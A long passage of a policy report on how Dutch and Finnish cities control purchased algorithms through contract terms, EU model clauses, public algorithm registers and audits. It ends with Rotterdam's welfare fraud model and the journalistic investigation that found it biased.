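In article 4, the vendor declares that the system is lawful, follows a reasoned approach, works accurately and correctly, and suits the purpose the city defined in advance. Neither text gives an error rate. A vendor whose software wrongly flags one home in twenty could call it accurate, so a city that wants a specific error rate has to set it elsewhere in the contract.

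### The compromise over trade secrets

A city has to answer to its residents for its decisions, but vendors often regard their source code as a trade secret. Article 5, the most original part of the terms, addresses this conflict by dividing information about a system into types and setting separate rules for each.

Procedural transparency covers the system's purpose, the choices and assumptions behind it, the categories of data used in its development, how humans are involved, the risks and the measures against them. The vendor must provide this information when the city first asks, and the city may publish it. The vendor must also complete an entry in a public algorithm register if the city wants one.

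This list closely resembles what Dutch courts already required of public authorities. In 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled in a case about nitrogen permits that an authority relying on partly automated decisions must disclose, fully and in time, the choices, data and assumptions behind them. A city cannot meet that duty if only its vendor knows the assumptions.

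Technical transparency covers the system's inner workings, which can include the source code, the development data, the reasons for choosing a model and its parameters, and performance information. The city may request this information only when an audit requires it. The city must keep confidential business information secret and destroy it after the audit, unless the law prevents this or the city needs the information in a dispute.

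The vendor can also give its source code to an independent auditor instead of the city. The city appoints the auditor, and the vendor pays any extra cost. Bergen op Zoom limits this option to code that is not open source. The city loses little by this, because few municipal departments could do much with the code themselves. Neither text lets the vendor choose the auditor, which would hurt the city much more.

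The terms include separate rules for explainability, the ability to explain an individual outcome. The vendor must help the city state the main factors behind a result and which changes in the input would have produced a different one. It must also provide all the technical information a resident needs to test the decision in an objection or in court. The city may share and publish what it receives.

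Trade secrets therefore have less protection than the audit rules suggest. Suppose a scoring model gives heavy weight to a home's water use. That weight is technical information, which the city must keep secret, but it may also be part of an explanation, which the city may publish. When the two rules overlap, Article 5.6 lets the city choose which one to apply. Vendors may well dislike this, but without it a city could fine someone based on evidence that the person was not allowed to see.

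During the contract, the vendor must deliver all this information at no extra charge, and it is in breach if it fails, however hard it tried. After the contract ends, the vendor only has to make an effort to deliver it, and the city pays a reasonable fee. Court cases can outlast contracts, so before it changes vendors, a city should collect the explanations it may need.

### Risk management, maintenance and audits

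Article 6 requires the vendor to identify the main risks of the city's use of the system, including discrimination and loss of control by the city, and to take measures against them. The vendor must document this work well enough for an auditor to check it.

Article 7 extends these duties beyond delivery, but only if the vendor provides the system as a service or maintains it. The vendor must then monitor the risks continuously, take further measures if the first ones fail, and tell the city about new risks. Bergen op Zoom added a duty to report changes, such as new techniques, variables or data sources. This is an improvement for software that changes after the sale, but the article gives the town no right to test an update before it goes live or to refuse it.

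Bergen op Zoom's other important addition, in article 5.7, requires the vendor to cooperate in an impact assessment if an initial questionnaire suggests that the system could harm fundamental rights. The assessment is a document that sets out the system's risks and the measures against them. The town can choose a national method for human rights and algorithms or a broader ethical one. The vendor must then take the measures that the town considers advisable. The town can therefore demand a change without first proving that the vendor broke a promise, a power that Amsterdam's draft does not offer.

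Article 8 sets out the audit right. The vendor must provide procedural and technical information, show how it managed risks, make staff available for interviews and let the auditor into its premises. The city then records in a report how far the vendor complies, sets a reasonable deadline for fixing any problems and may publish the conclusions. A vendor that misses the deadline is automatically in default. Under Dutch law the city can then claim damages or end the contract without further warning, though it cannot end the contract if the breach is too minor.

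An audit under Amsterdam's draft tests compliance with the algorithm terms, while Bergen op Zoom's covers the whole agreement, including any error rate the town had written into another part of the contract. Bergen op Zoom also requires the vendor to let the town check the repairs.

Both texts allow at most one audit per calendar year. The city pays its auditor, and it pays the vendor a reasonable fee for its other work on the audit unless the vendor turns out to have broken the terms on important points. The annual limit protects vendors from frequent inspections, but it is less reasonable for a system that the vendor updates every month.

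Under article 9, the vendor pays the cost of its other duties unless the parties agree otherwise. Bergen op Zoom added staff training in Dutch on how the system works and what can go wrong, but the town pays for it.

### A contested fine

Suppose a Dutch town has used Bergen op Zoom's terms to buy software that scores every home from 0 to 100 for unlicensed holiday letting. Officials fine a woman whose flat scored 91. She says she has never let the flat to anyone, and files an objection within the six weeks that Dutch law allows.

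The officials first ask the vendor for an explanation under article 5.4. The vendor replies that the score was based mainly on high water use and an online advert that the software had matched to her address. It adds that the score would have been 38 without the advert. The town may pass this explanation on to her. She points out that the balcony in the advert belongs to her upstairs neighbour, and the town withdraws the fine without needing the source code or an audit.

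Article 5.4 says that the city must be able to explain the system at all times, but it sets no deadline for the vendor's reply. This is a weakness because the city usually has to decide on an objection within six weeks of the end of the objection period, or twelve if it uses an advisory committee. A careful buyer would add a deadline of about ten days.

Suppose the vendor refuses because it considers its matching method secret. The town can answer that the method is part of the explanation and that article 5.6 lets it choose the more favourable rule. If the vendor still refuses, it is in breach. But the automatic default in article 8 applies only to repairs ordered in an audit report, so the town would normally have to send a written warning with a reasonable deadline. By the time that deadline passes, the town may have to decide on the objection without the information, and it would probably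 have to drop the fine. The terms set no penalty for this breach, so the town would have to claim damages and prove its loss.

The wrong match could also have affected other residents. Under article 8 the town can order an audit, and the vendor must give the source code to the town or the independent auditor. If the auditor finds that one match in twelve is wrong, the town can set a repair deadline of, say, thirty days and then check the result. If the town has already had an audit that year, the vendor can refuse a second one until January. The town might still ask for a sample of matched adverts, because article 8 limits only the number of audits and obliges the vendor to cooperate with other kinds of checks.

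If the vendor does not make the repair within the thirty days, it is in default and the town can start to leave the contract, provided the town can manage without the software.

### From Amsterdam to the EU model clauses

From the start, Amsterdam wanted other governments to use its terms. In 2020 it joined Helsinki, the innovation foundation Nesta, the Mozilla Foundation and the AI Now Institute, an American research group, in asking the European Commission to support common purchasing requirements for algorithms. Several Dutch municipalities, regional governments and agencies began introducing the terms and collecting suppliers' comments for a second version.

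The text was written for Dutch law, so it needed more than translation for use across Europe. *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems*, by Prinsen, who worked for the city, and Naves, a lawyer at the Dutch firm Pels Rijcken, explains that the new draft kept Amsterdam's provisions on data ownership, audits and transparency. The draft also added requirements from the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which was then still a proposal. More than 40 experts reviewed the work in two online roundtables, according to CIDOB's *Responsible use of AI in European local authorities*.

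The first full set of clauses appeared in 2023. The current version, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), is dated February and was published in March. It came with a commentary and a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk. The clauses are voluntary for public buyers, and the Commission states in a disclaimer that they do not reflect its official position.

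The high-risk version specifies in much more detail than Amsterdam's draft how the vendor must build and document the system. The system must keep logs and let staff disregard its output or stop it safely. If the vendor has reason to think the system no longer complies, the vendor must correct the system immediately and inform the buyer, even without an audit. The buyer may have an audit once a year or in connection with any substantial modification. That is better than Amsterdam's fixed annual limit, although changes the vendor planned in its original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

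The EU text is weaker on explanations because the European Commission marks the article on explaining individual outcomes as optional, whereas Amsterdam's terms include that duty in every contract. If a buyer includes the article, the vendor must provide any source code and data sets needed to explain a decision, and the buyer may share them with the person affected to the extent necessary. Unlike Amsterdam's terms, the EU clauses do not let the vendor choose to show its code only to an independent auditor. A vendor that cares about secrecy therefore has a strong reason to ask the buyer to leave the article out, and a hurried buyer may agree.

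Sanchez-Graells, a specialist in procurement law, makes a broader objection in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*. He calls the clauses "primarily an empty regulatory shell" because they leave the most important requirements to annexes that are blank or nearly so. The annex on accuracy, for example, contains only an instruction to the buyer to describe the required levels. He expects buyers without much expertise to copy emerging technical standards or accept what vendors propose, and he argues that buyers with enough expertise to fill in the annexes would hardly need the clauses.

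Sanchez-Graells is right about accuracy, and Amsterdam's draft has the same weakness. But his objection is less convincing for the audit article, which specifies what the vendor must show, who pays and what happens after a missed deadline. A small town can use that article without knowing anything about machine learning, at least until it has to choose an auditor. He would prefer an independent authority that decides whether public bodies may buy a given AI system. That would help small towns more than any template, but it requires legislation, while a town can attach the clauses to its next tender.

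### What the AI Act changes for cities

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including those for certain uses in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential public services. A model that helps decide who receives welfare benefits would normally count as high-risk. Software that reads number plates for parking fines probably does not, because a plate is not a biometric feature and Amsterdam collects these fines through its tax authorities.

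This distinction affects which clauses a city is likely to use. Amsterdam's terms apply to the parking software because it helps prepare decisions about residents. A city that follows the EU scheme would probably choose the light version for the same software, which in 2023 had no default provisions on corrective action or audits. In 2023 Sanchez-Graells expected most AI purchases to fall under the light version, and considers the 2025 changes minor. A city that wants an audit right for its parking cameras should therefore take it from the high-risk version or from Amsterdam's text.

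The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The delay makes contracts more useful for now, because a city can require risk management, logs and human oversight in a tender today, and the contract will bind the vendor to them more than a year before the law requires them.

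The act also requires public authorities, including the city, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, as *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an overview of the act, explains. This duty has been postponed. It will be hard to fulfil without the vendor's help, yet the EU clauses make the vendor's cooperation optional. Bergen op Zoom's article 5.7 is a better model because it requires both the cooperation and the measures that follow.

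### Use in tenders and in Rotterdam

Amsterdam used its terms while they were still a draft. Both draft versions appear in public tender documents on TenderNed, the Dutch government's tender site, as does Bergen op Zoom's final text. These documents show only what the buyers asked for. Whether the terms give a city control over a vendor depends on what happens when the city requests an explanation or sends in an auditor.

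Rotterdam was slower to adopt such terms, although it had helped write some as a member of a Dutch consortium on public control of algorithms. *Werken aan verantwoorde algoritmisering* (Wieringa, Elschot and colleagues, 2023), the city's evaluation of its own controls, found that it was not yet using them. In July 2023 Rotterdam still bought algorithms under its ordinary IT terms, but its algorithm experts had begun working with the purchasing department on an adapted version that would allow for human rights assessments.

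The evaluation also found that Rotterdam's experts believed they were missing many of the algorithms in use, including ones the city had bought, because staff often didn't recognise them as algorithms. An official who thinks he is buying ordinary planning software has no reason to attach special terms to it. The city had two outside experts for this work, each employed for about three days a week, so they could hardly have read every tender.

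Amsterdam has a similar capacity problem. Alfrink and colleagues interviewed 17 of its civil servants who work with AI and concluded that cities must expand their ability to develop and run such systems responsibly. The audit article does little for a city that has nobody to plan the audit or judge the vendor's repairs.

### The camera-vehicle purchase

Amsterdam tried a different way to control a vendor for a new camera service, which would use vehicles to spot objects such as building containers, scaffolding and portable toilets in the street. The city developed the image-recognition models itself to have more control over the data, and used a tender to find a company to supply and run the vehicles. *When 'doing ethics' meets public procurement of smart city technology* (2023), a case study of the purchase, describes how design researchers helped the city prepare the tender.

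They looked at the vehicle and its presence in the street, the handling of data, the work of officials, and democratic decision-making. Many requirements that would normally have become specifications for the contractor became rules for a joint design process with residents. This suits AI because when a city writes a tender, it often can't foresee everything residents will object to. The tender obliged the company to help residents and others take part, so the city could ask for their input without renegotiating the contract.

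ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025) gives the fullest account of what followed. The city budgeted €30,000 for participation. It surveyed 862 residents, discussed the plans with a group of about 40 and worked closely with a panel of 15, which included critics of AI. Some participants in the larger group asked whether the vehicle should exist, and the project team let them discuss it.

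The City of Amsterdam (2024) calls the vehicle a "scan bike" and reports that residents and designers considered four levels of data storage, from keeping many images to keeping only the location of an object. ECNL lists changes to how long the city keeps data, the vehicle's appearance, and when, where and how often it scans. The process also added months to development. ECNL helped create the method that the city was testing, so it had an interest in a good result, but the changes it lists are specific.

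Oversight went further in this case than it had under the standard terms in Rotterdam, because the design of a real system changed. But the city made most of these changes before the system was in regular use, and it had developed the system's models itself. Like Barcelona with Decidim, it did not have to make an unwilling vendor fix a finished product. ECNL credits the participation clause in the tender and does not mention the algorithm terms, so the case is better evidence for early design work than for audit rights.

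### General-purpose AI vendors

Amsterdam's terms assume that a vendor sells a system for a problem the city has defined in advance. A general-purpose chatbot isn't tied to a predefined problem, and staff may use it both to summarise reports and to draft permit decisions. Drafting a permit decision arguably brings the chatbot within article 1, because it then helps to prepare a decision about a resident.

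A chatbot vendor could accept parts of the text quite easily, since large software companies can agree not to use a customer's data for other purposes and can describe a model's purpose and known risks. Article 5.4 is much harder to accept. A vendor of a simple scoring model can say which factors produced a score and what would have changed it, but nobody can reliably do this for a long answer from a large language model, so an honest vendor should refuse to promise it.

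A leading AI company could in principle show its code and training data to an independent auditor under the audit article, but it is unlikely to do so for one city, because giving every municipal customer the same right would mean hundreds of inspections a year. Cities have a better chance if they jointly demand one shared audit, which is a good argument for common texts such as the EU clauses or the vendor agreement of the GovAI Coalition, a network of American public agencies.

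Many cities will buy the chatbot from a smaller firm that built its product on someone else's model. That firm may be eager enough to accept every term, including a promise to provide technical information it doesn't have. The European Commission partly addresses this by requiring vendors to describe any third-party pre-trained systems and their licences. Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required most makers of general-purpose models to give some documentation to firms that build on them. Neither rule entitles the smaller firm to the model's training data.

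A city that cannot get the terms it wants can still limit how it uses the product. For example, it can let staff use a chatbot to summarise reports but forbid them to use it for decisions about residents. The city then depends on its staff to follow the rule, and the vendor's contract will not help if they don't.

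## The public algorithm registers of Helsinki and Amsterdam

The algorithm register mentioned in Amsterdam's contract terms opened on 28 September 2020. Helsinki launched its own the same day, and the two were the world's first, according to Good News from Finland's *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch world's first open AI registers*. Saidot, a Finnish company that helps public bodies explain their AI, developed both registers.

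Both registers started with only a few systems. The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers* lists four chatbots and a library system for Helsinki. Amsterdam began with its parking cameras, a tool that sorts residents' reports about public space, and a model that estimated how likely a home was to be an illegal holiday let. Both cities planned to add more systems that autumn.

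### Two entries, field by field

City of Helsinki's *International House Helsinki Chatbot Into* is a fairly detailed register entry for a chatbot that serves people who have moved to the region from abroad. The chatbot is meant to answer newcomers' questions at any hour and spare staff the routine ones. Its data consists of sample questions collected by city staff, which contain no personal data, and conversation logs, which the city deletes after 30 days. Staff wrote the answers, and IBM's Watson Assistant software identifies the user's question. For human oversight, the system collects the topics it could not handle, and staff write new answers. The only risk the entry lists is that users type in personal details, so the system automatically deletes social security numbers and email addresses from the logs. The entry names IBM as the supplier and gives an official's email address and phone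 number.

The non-discrimination field is the most useful. In it, the city admits that the chatbot works only in English and cannot correct spelling mistakes, which may limit its use by people who are not native speakers. That is a serious flaw in a service for immigrants, and the city deserves credit for publishing it. The performance field is weaker because it omits the share of correct answers, which the city measures. Readers can use the form at the bottom to say whether the information was useful, but not whether the chatbot was.

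A resident who got a wrong answer from Into could phone the responsible official, which is more than most cities offer. She would also know to ask to see IBM's contract. But the entry contains nothing about that contract, so she could not tell whether the city has the right to demand a version that handles spelling mistakes.

Amsterdam's parking entry describes a system that can cost people money. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Tax enforcement parking enforcement*, cars with cameras monitor more than 190,000 parking spaces. The software reads each number plate and makes bystanders and unrelated plates unrecognisable while the car is still moving. It then sends the plate to the National Parking Register to check for a payment or permit. The municipality classes the system as "impactful" and lists three reviews of its risks: a quick privacy scan, an ethical review and a data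 protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU privacy law requires when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

A driver who had paid and still received a fine could learn from this that the mistake might be in the payment records rather than the camera. She could also ask for the DPIA by name. She would still have to file an objection to get the fine cancelled, as she would without the register.

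Amsterdam's entries can include frank warnings about vendors. In its entry for a generative AI tool that started in November 2024, the city warns that a supplier could use documents given to a chatbot to train its model further. The entry also has a field for a link to the underlying record, which only city staff can open.

### Floridi's case for registers and the reply

Soon after the launch, the philosopher Luciano Floridi made the case for registers in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*. He liked that the two cities treated AI as an ordinary utility, and he expected other cities to learn from the entries which systems worked. His boldest claim was that it does not matter whether anyone reads a register, because officials who know that someone may be watching will make better choices about AI from the start. He acknowledged that openness alone might not create trust, and he thought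 residents' feedback should have "some real teeth".

In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) replied that the cities had listed their harmless systems and left out the contested ones. Neither register covered law enforcement or welfare decisions, where algorithms had done the most damage. The Dutch government had resigned that year after the tax office, relying partly on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. The registers also covered only the cities' own systems. Amsterdam's parking entry left out the commercial scanning vehicles operating there, and its entry on crowd monitoring did not mention that the police were testing face recognition in the same places.

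Cath and Jansen called the result "ethics theater", by analogy with security checks that make people feel safe without making them safer. They worried that a short list of friendly chatbots would make residents more comfortable with urban AI in general, including systems not on the list. They also objected that a register covers a system once the city has decided to use it, so it does little to raise the question of whether the city needs the system.

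A voluntary register does little to bind a city. Between January and August 2021, for example, Amsterdam removed two entries from its register's homepage without a clear explanation. One covered a camera system that checked whether people kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic.

This dispute is partly about values, but each side also made a prediction. Floridi's mechanism works only if officials can't easily avoid being watched, and when registration is voluntary, the official with the most to hide can leave a system out. Cath and Jansen thought the cities were unlikely ever to add their most sensitive systems.

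### What the two registers contained in 2026

Helsinki's register fits their prediction. In September 2026 the City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki* had nine entries, up from five at launch. Eight are chatbots, one of which is no longer in use, and the ninth is the library system. None helps decide about welfare or enforce rules. At least four came from outside companies. The Danish firm Lyngsoe built the library system, and IBM supplied Into and the finance department's chatbot (City of Helsinki's *Talbotti*), as well as the discontinued chatbot for outdoor activities (City of Helsinki's *Helsinki chatbot*).

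In *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services*, the city describes the register as a constantly updated window to all the AI systems it is using. Both claims are doubtful. The entries don't show when they were last changed, and the one for the library system still lists the system as in the deployment phase, although the library introduced it in May 2019. The city's introduction to the register also mentions several AI pilots "across sectors", yet almost everything on the list is a chatbot.

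The missing welfare systems may have a more innocent explanation. Since 2017 a national agency, Kela, has handled basic social assistance in Finland, so Helsinki has less use than a Dutch city for a model that detects benefit fraud. Its next purchases may be a better test of the register. In *Kutsu markkinavuoropuheluun* (2026), the City of Helsinki invited vendors on 30 April to preliminary talks about a number plate camera system. If the city buys one, listing it in the register will matter far more than listing a chatbot that recommends books.

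Amsterdam has done much better than Cath and Jansen expected. In April 2026 the Algorithm Register listed 61 entries under *Municipality of Amsterdam*, of which 45 were in use, 11 out of use and 5 in development. The city classed 32 of the 61 as impactful. These include tools that offset other income against welfare payments, find residents at risk of serious debt, and compare faces when people register with the city. Even Smart Check, an abandoned model for screening welfare applications, has an entry. The holiday-let model from 2020 is still listed, now as out of use, which is better than removing entries without explanation, as happened in 2021.

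The field for impact assessments is empty in 33 of the 61 entries. Most of these entries describe minor tools, such as one that locates lampposts, for which an empty field is probably harmless. But five describe systems that are both impactful and in use, including the face comparison system. A reader can't tell whether the city never assessed these systems or never filled in the field.

Users had complained about this years earlier. In 2023 ICTU, a foundation that carries out digital projects for the Dutch government, interviewed 50 people about the national register, which uses the same form. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023) lists empty and badly completed fields first among their complaints. Interviewees suggested standard answers such as "not done" or "not necessary", which would have solved the problem with little effort. They also found that searching for "parkeren",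 Dutch for "to park", returned no results, while "parkeer" did.

Amsterdam seems to update its entries in batches. It changed 58 of the 61 between 9 and 17 September 2025, then none for more than six months. The overview does not show who supplied each system. At least six entries name an outside product, including a Salesforce chatbot, a PolyAI voicebot and Google's Gemini, but the share of purchased systems is probably much higher. A councillor who wanted to know everything the city had bought from one company would have to go through the individual entries.

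### Coverage across the Netherlands

Amsterdam merged its own register into the national Algorithm Register on 1 January 2025, partly to save management costs, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). The national register opened in December 2022 with 109 algorithms from 14 organisations. By April 2026 it had more than 1,300 from over 500 organisations, and the interior ministry hoped to reach 1,600 that year.

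These totals show that many public bodies take part, but not how much each leaves out. Bagchi (2025) examined these omissions in *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, a study for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. On 4 September 2025 the register contained 1,074 algorithms, 662 of them from municipalities. Registration was voluntary, and the ten largest cities differed greatly in what they registered.

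Bagchi also tested the cities by asking each of them, under the Dutch open government act, for the impact assessments of the algorithms it had used since January 2022 to detect fraud or build risk profiles in welfare or enforcement. The law gives an authority four weeks to decide, with a possible extension of two.

| City | Register entries | Response to the records request |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 66 | Documents, three to four months late |
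| Utrecht | 41 | Documents, three to four months late |
| The Hague | 37 | No documents after more than six months |
| Rotterdam | 18 | Some documents after seven months, without a reply |
| Groningen | 15 | Documents within weeks |
| Tilburg | 13 | Had no impact assessments |
| Eindhoven | 2 | Answered that it used no such algorithms |
| Almere | 1 | Answered that it used no such algorithms |
| Breda | 0 | No documents after more than six months |
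| Nijmegen | 0 | Documents on time |

The number of entries in a city's register is a poor guide to how open the city is. Nijmegen had registered no algorithms, yet it was the only city to send the requested documents on time. Eindhoven first tried to suspend the request, saying it was too large, and a month later answered that it had no such algorithms, which Bagchi found odd.

Tilburg is the best evidence for Cath and Jansen's argument. It had registered 13 algorithms, none of which detected fraud or profiled people. But Bagchi found that the city did use algorithms of the kind she had asked about, and had not done an impact assessment for any of them. Breda is nearly as good an example. Follow the Money had reported in 2024 that the city combined data on residents of poor neighbourhoods to look for fraud and crime, and kept doing so although it knew it had no legal basis. None of this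 was in the register, so the watchful public that Floridi described could not deter the city.

Bagchi ended up with usable documents on eleven systems from four cities. Seven were meant to find people breaking rules and four to help residents, for example by spotting debts early. Most were simple filters, such as one that finds welfare recipients whose assets exceed the legal limit. None made decisions automatically.

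The documents contained information that a register entry leaves out. Amsterdam's DIAfragma, for example, combines data on low-income households so that the city can offer them support. Its entry lists a DPIA and an ethical review. In the minutes of the ethical review, however, officials wrote that they were still looking for a legal basis and were ahead of the legislator. A resident who saw only that the two reviews were listed would probably have assumed that the system had passed them.

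### What the city auditors found

Rotterdam's auditor, which had more access than any outsider, found a large gap in the city's algorithm register. Members of the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, had asked the government about Rotterdam's lack of an overview of its algorithms, and the city then set up a register. In its follow-up report of May 2024, the auditor still identified more than 60 possibly risky algorithms, some of them very advanced. That September the register had 20 entries, eight of them high-risk, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*. Even if all 20 were among the algorithms the auditor identified, at least two thirds of the auditor's list would be missing from the register.

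Comparisons between cities are less reliable, because each decides for itself which systems to list. Rotterdam's current rules, presented to the council in *Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028* (Versteeg, 2025), exempt tools that only summarise or visualise data. Amsterdam lists several dashboards that Rotterdam could probably leave out, including one on demonstrations. So part of the difference between Amsterdam's 66 entries and Rotterdam's 18 comes from different listing rules. Rotterdam also keeps a more detailed internal register, which includes systems in development and the names of the officials responsible. This is sensible, since staff need the detail more than the public does, but it means officials can know about a system long before residents do.

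Amsterdam's court of audit examined the city's control framework, a set of seven instruments for assessing algorithms, and how it worked for three algorithms. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the city's reply, repeats the audit's finding that the framework adequately covered 49 of 61 relevant risks. One of the auditors' five recommendations was to add missing algorithms to the register and improve its entries. The auditors also wanted the city's executive, not its officials, to decide whether an algorithm was fair enough to use.

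The executive accepted all five. It promised that high-risk algorithms would need its approval, and that by the end of 2024 it would work out how to inform residents personally when an existing algorithm used their data. It had also just announced seven measures to make the register better known and easier to use, in response to a council motion. The 33 empty fields in 2026 suggest that the promise about quality was the hardest to keep.

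Utrecht had the second-highest number of entries in Bagchi's table. In December 2025, its own auditor found in *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (Gemeente Utrecht, 2025) that staff applied the internal guidelines inconsistently and that the city mostly failed to follow up or monitor the risks it had identified. A city can therefore register many algorithms and still have weak control over them. The auditor advised Utrecht to improve the register and to separate algorithms with a real impact from the small ones, which would also help readers find a fraud model among entries for traffic counters.

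### Whether an entry has changed a system

There seems to be no documented case in which a register entry in either city led to a complaint, a council vote on a system or a change by a vendor. Such cases may exist without a record of what prompted them, since a resident's phone call to an official about a chatbot leaves little trace. But the cities have good reason to publicise a success. Helsinki's *Get to know AI Register* explains the register's purpose and invites feedback, but gives no example of a change that resulted from feedback.

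Politicians have debated the registers themselves. Besides the motion in Amsterdam, a 2023 motion in Almere called for a register modelled on those of Helsinki and Amsterdam. It failed because the city preferred to join the national register, where it had published one algorithm two years later. Members of the Tweede Kamer have asked the government to register the tools that estimate whether young offenders will reoffend. In each case, politicians were trying to get systems into a register rather than responding to something they had read in one.

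Vendors have had little reason to react either. An entry like the one for Into names IBM but includes no error rate, deadline or comparison with a competitor, so it gives IBM nothing to fix. The registers mostly help people learn what a system does, which is the first step of oversight. This is a real benefit, but much smaller than the one Floridi had in mind, and it helps professionals more than residents. Bagchi, for example, started with the national register to see what the cities had disclosed, then relied on the open government act for the rest.

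Bagchi recommends making registration compulsory for algorithms with a real impact and requiring cities to publish their impact assessments without waiting for a request. Publishing the assessments is probably the more valuable proposal, because they contained the most revealing information. A letter to the Tweede Kamer (2023) shows that the Dutch government was already considering compulsory registration, but the register was still voluntary when Bagchi published her study in November 2025.

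A city can do part of this through its contracts, without a new law. It could go further than Amsterdam's terms and refuse delivery until the register entry is complete and includes an error rate measured on the city's own cases. Rotterdam has announced a purchasing guide that will set out what the city requires of AI vendors and where it will be flexible. If the guide makes a complete register entry a fixed requirement, officials will at least learn about each system they buy under it before they use it.

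## Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam and Amsterdam each tried out a model that selected welfare claims for investigation. Each city held the code, the data and the trained model, so neither had to ask a vendor to explain or repair the system. The cases therefore show how much control a city has when it already holds what other cities try to obtain through contracts.

Neither model could reject a claim, but a claimant flagged by either one might have to hand over bank statements, come in for an interview or let investigators into her home. Even a small error in her paperwork could delay or reduce her benefits.

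### How Rotterdam took over Accenture's model

Rotterdam's research and welfare departments commissioned their model in 2016. The city's report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2018), names the consulting firm Accenture and a local university of applied sciences as the contractors. The team trained the model on past welfare investigations to rank current claimants by how likely they were to be receiving too much, whether through fraud or an honest mistake on a form.

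The city tested the model in 2017. Investigators examined 151 people with high scores and 101 picked at random, without knowing who belonged to which group. They ended benefits or reclaimed money in 40 per cent of the high-scoring cases and 31 per cent of the random ones. With groups this small, a gap of that size would turn up by chance about one time in eight. The evidence was stronger for ending benefits altogether, which happened in 22.5 per cent of the high-scoring cases and 8.9 per cent of the random ones. The team concluded that the model worked and estimated that it could save the city about €2 million a year.

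In the test, everyone in the high-scoring group already appeared in the city's fraud records, compared with 31 per cent of the random group. The team warned that a model that keeps selecting the same people could reinforce itself. The test did not measure whether the model wrongly selected some groups of people more than others.

Gemeente Rotterdam acknowledges in the report that it had little expertise. Its workstations could not run the statistical software, so the project team rented a server through Accenture's cloud platform. The research department was supposed to become the city's centre of expertise but showed limited interest. The managers who had commissioned the work found it hard to steer, and many decisions fell to the project team.

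Accenture's contract ended in 2018. A spokesperson later said the company had delivered a "startup model" and handed it to the city, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an investigation by WIRED and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Rotterdam then developed the model itself and retrained it every year. On average, the city used the scores to select about 1,000 of its 30,000 welfare recipients a year for investigation.

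### The 2021 audit and the suspension

Rotterdam's internal auditors were the first to examine the model. According to the city's defence in *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops, 2021), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, they found that the developers had thought carefully about preventing bias. The city also said that the model used no protected characteristics such as nationality, but the model did use gender, which Dutch equal treatment law also protects.

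The city's independent audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, was much more critical in April 2021. Its report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") found that the city had not organised responsibility for the model properly and that nobody could trace the ethical choices behind it. Claimants could not find out how the model had contributed to their invitation for a review. The office also objected to the use of low literacy as an input. People who struggle to read and write Dutch are more often migrants, so the model could select people by origin without using data on nationality.

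The city's executive accepted all six of the office's recommendations. Within days the trade union federation FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) urged the council to halt the profiling until it was clear whether the city could do it lawfully. The national government declined to order a stop, saying that cities are responsible for their own compliance with the law.

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, though accounts of the date range from immediately after the audit to late that year. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had found bias it could not remove, even after changing the selection of variables four times. The audit probably influenced the decision too, because the city had controlled the model since 2018 and could have run such tests much earlier.

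### What journalists found in Rotterdam's files

Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries. According to its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities willing to share its code. The city released the trained model only when court action seemed possible, and it released the training data by accident. It had sent a web page with a chart for each variable, and the page's source code contained records of the 12,707 people in the training data, without their names.

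The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree was a short series of yes-or-no questions that corrected errors left by the earlier trees. The model used 315 inputs, of which 54 were caseworkers' subjective judgements. For one field, it registered only whether a caseworker had written a comment. As Pulitzer Center explains, a note that a claimant "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note saying the opposite. Half the people in the data had the code 0 for their native language, and the city did not know what the code meant.

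Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how the journalists isolated the effect of gender. They made two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and ran both through the model. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to get a high-risk score. When the journalists changed the language variables in the same way, people who struggled with Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to get that score as people who spoke it well.

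Age had the strongest effect on the model's scores, and young people scored highest. Their high scores were based on very little data, as the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

These tests show that the model placed some groups under more suspicion than others, but not that it was wrong more often about women than about men. To test that, the journalists needed the investigation outcomes, which the city withheld. The version they tested dates from 2020 and 2021, so its faults cannot be attributed to Accenture alone. In the 2017 pilot, women made up a smaller share of the people with high scores than of the randomly selected group.

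The model was also not very good at finding irregularities. According to Rotterdam's documents, it was 50 per cent better than random selection, while Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face called it "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh, but random checks found irregularities in about 21 per cent of cases, and even if the model raised that to 32 per cent, about two in three investigations would have found nothing.

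### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

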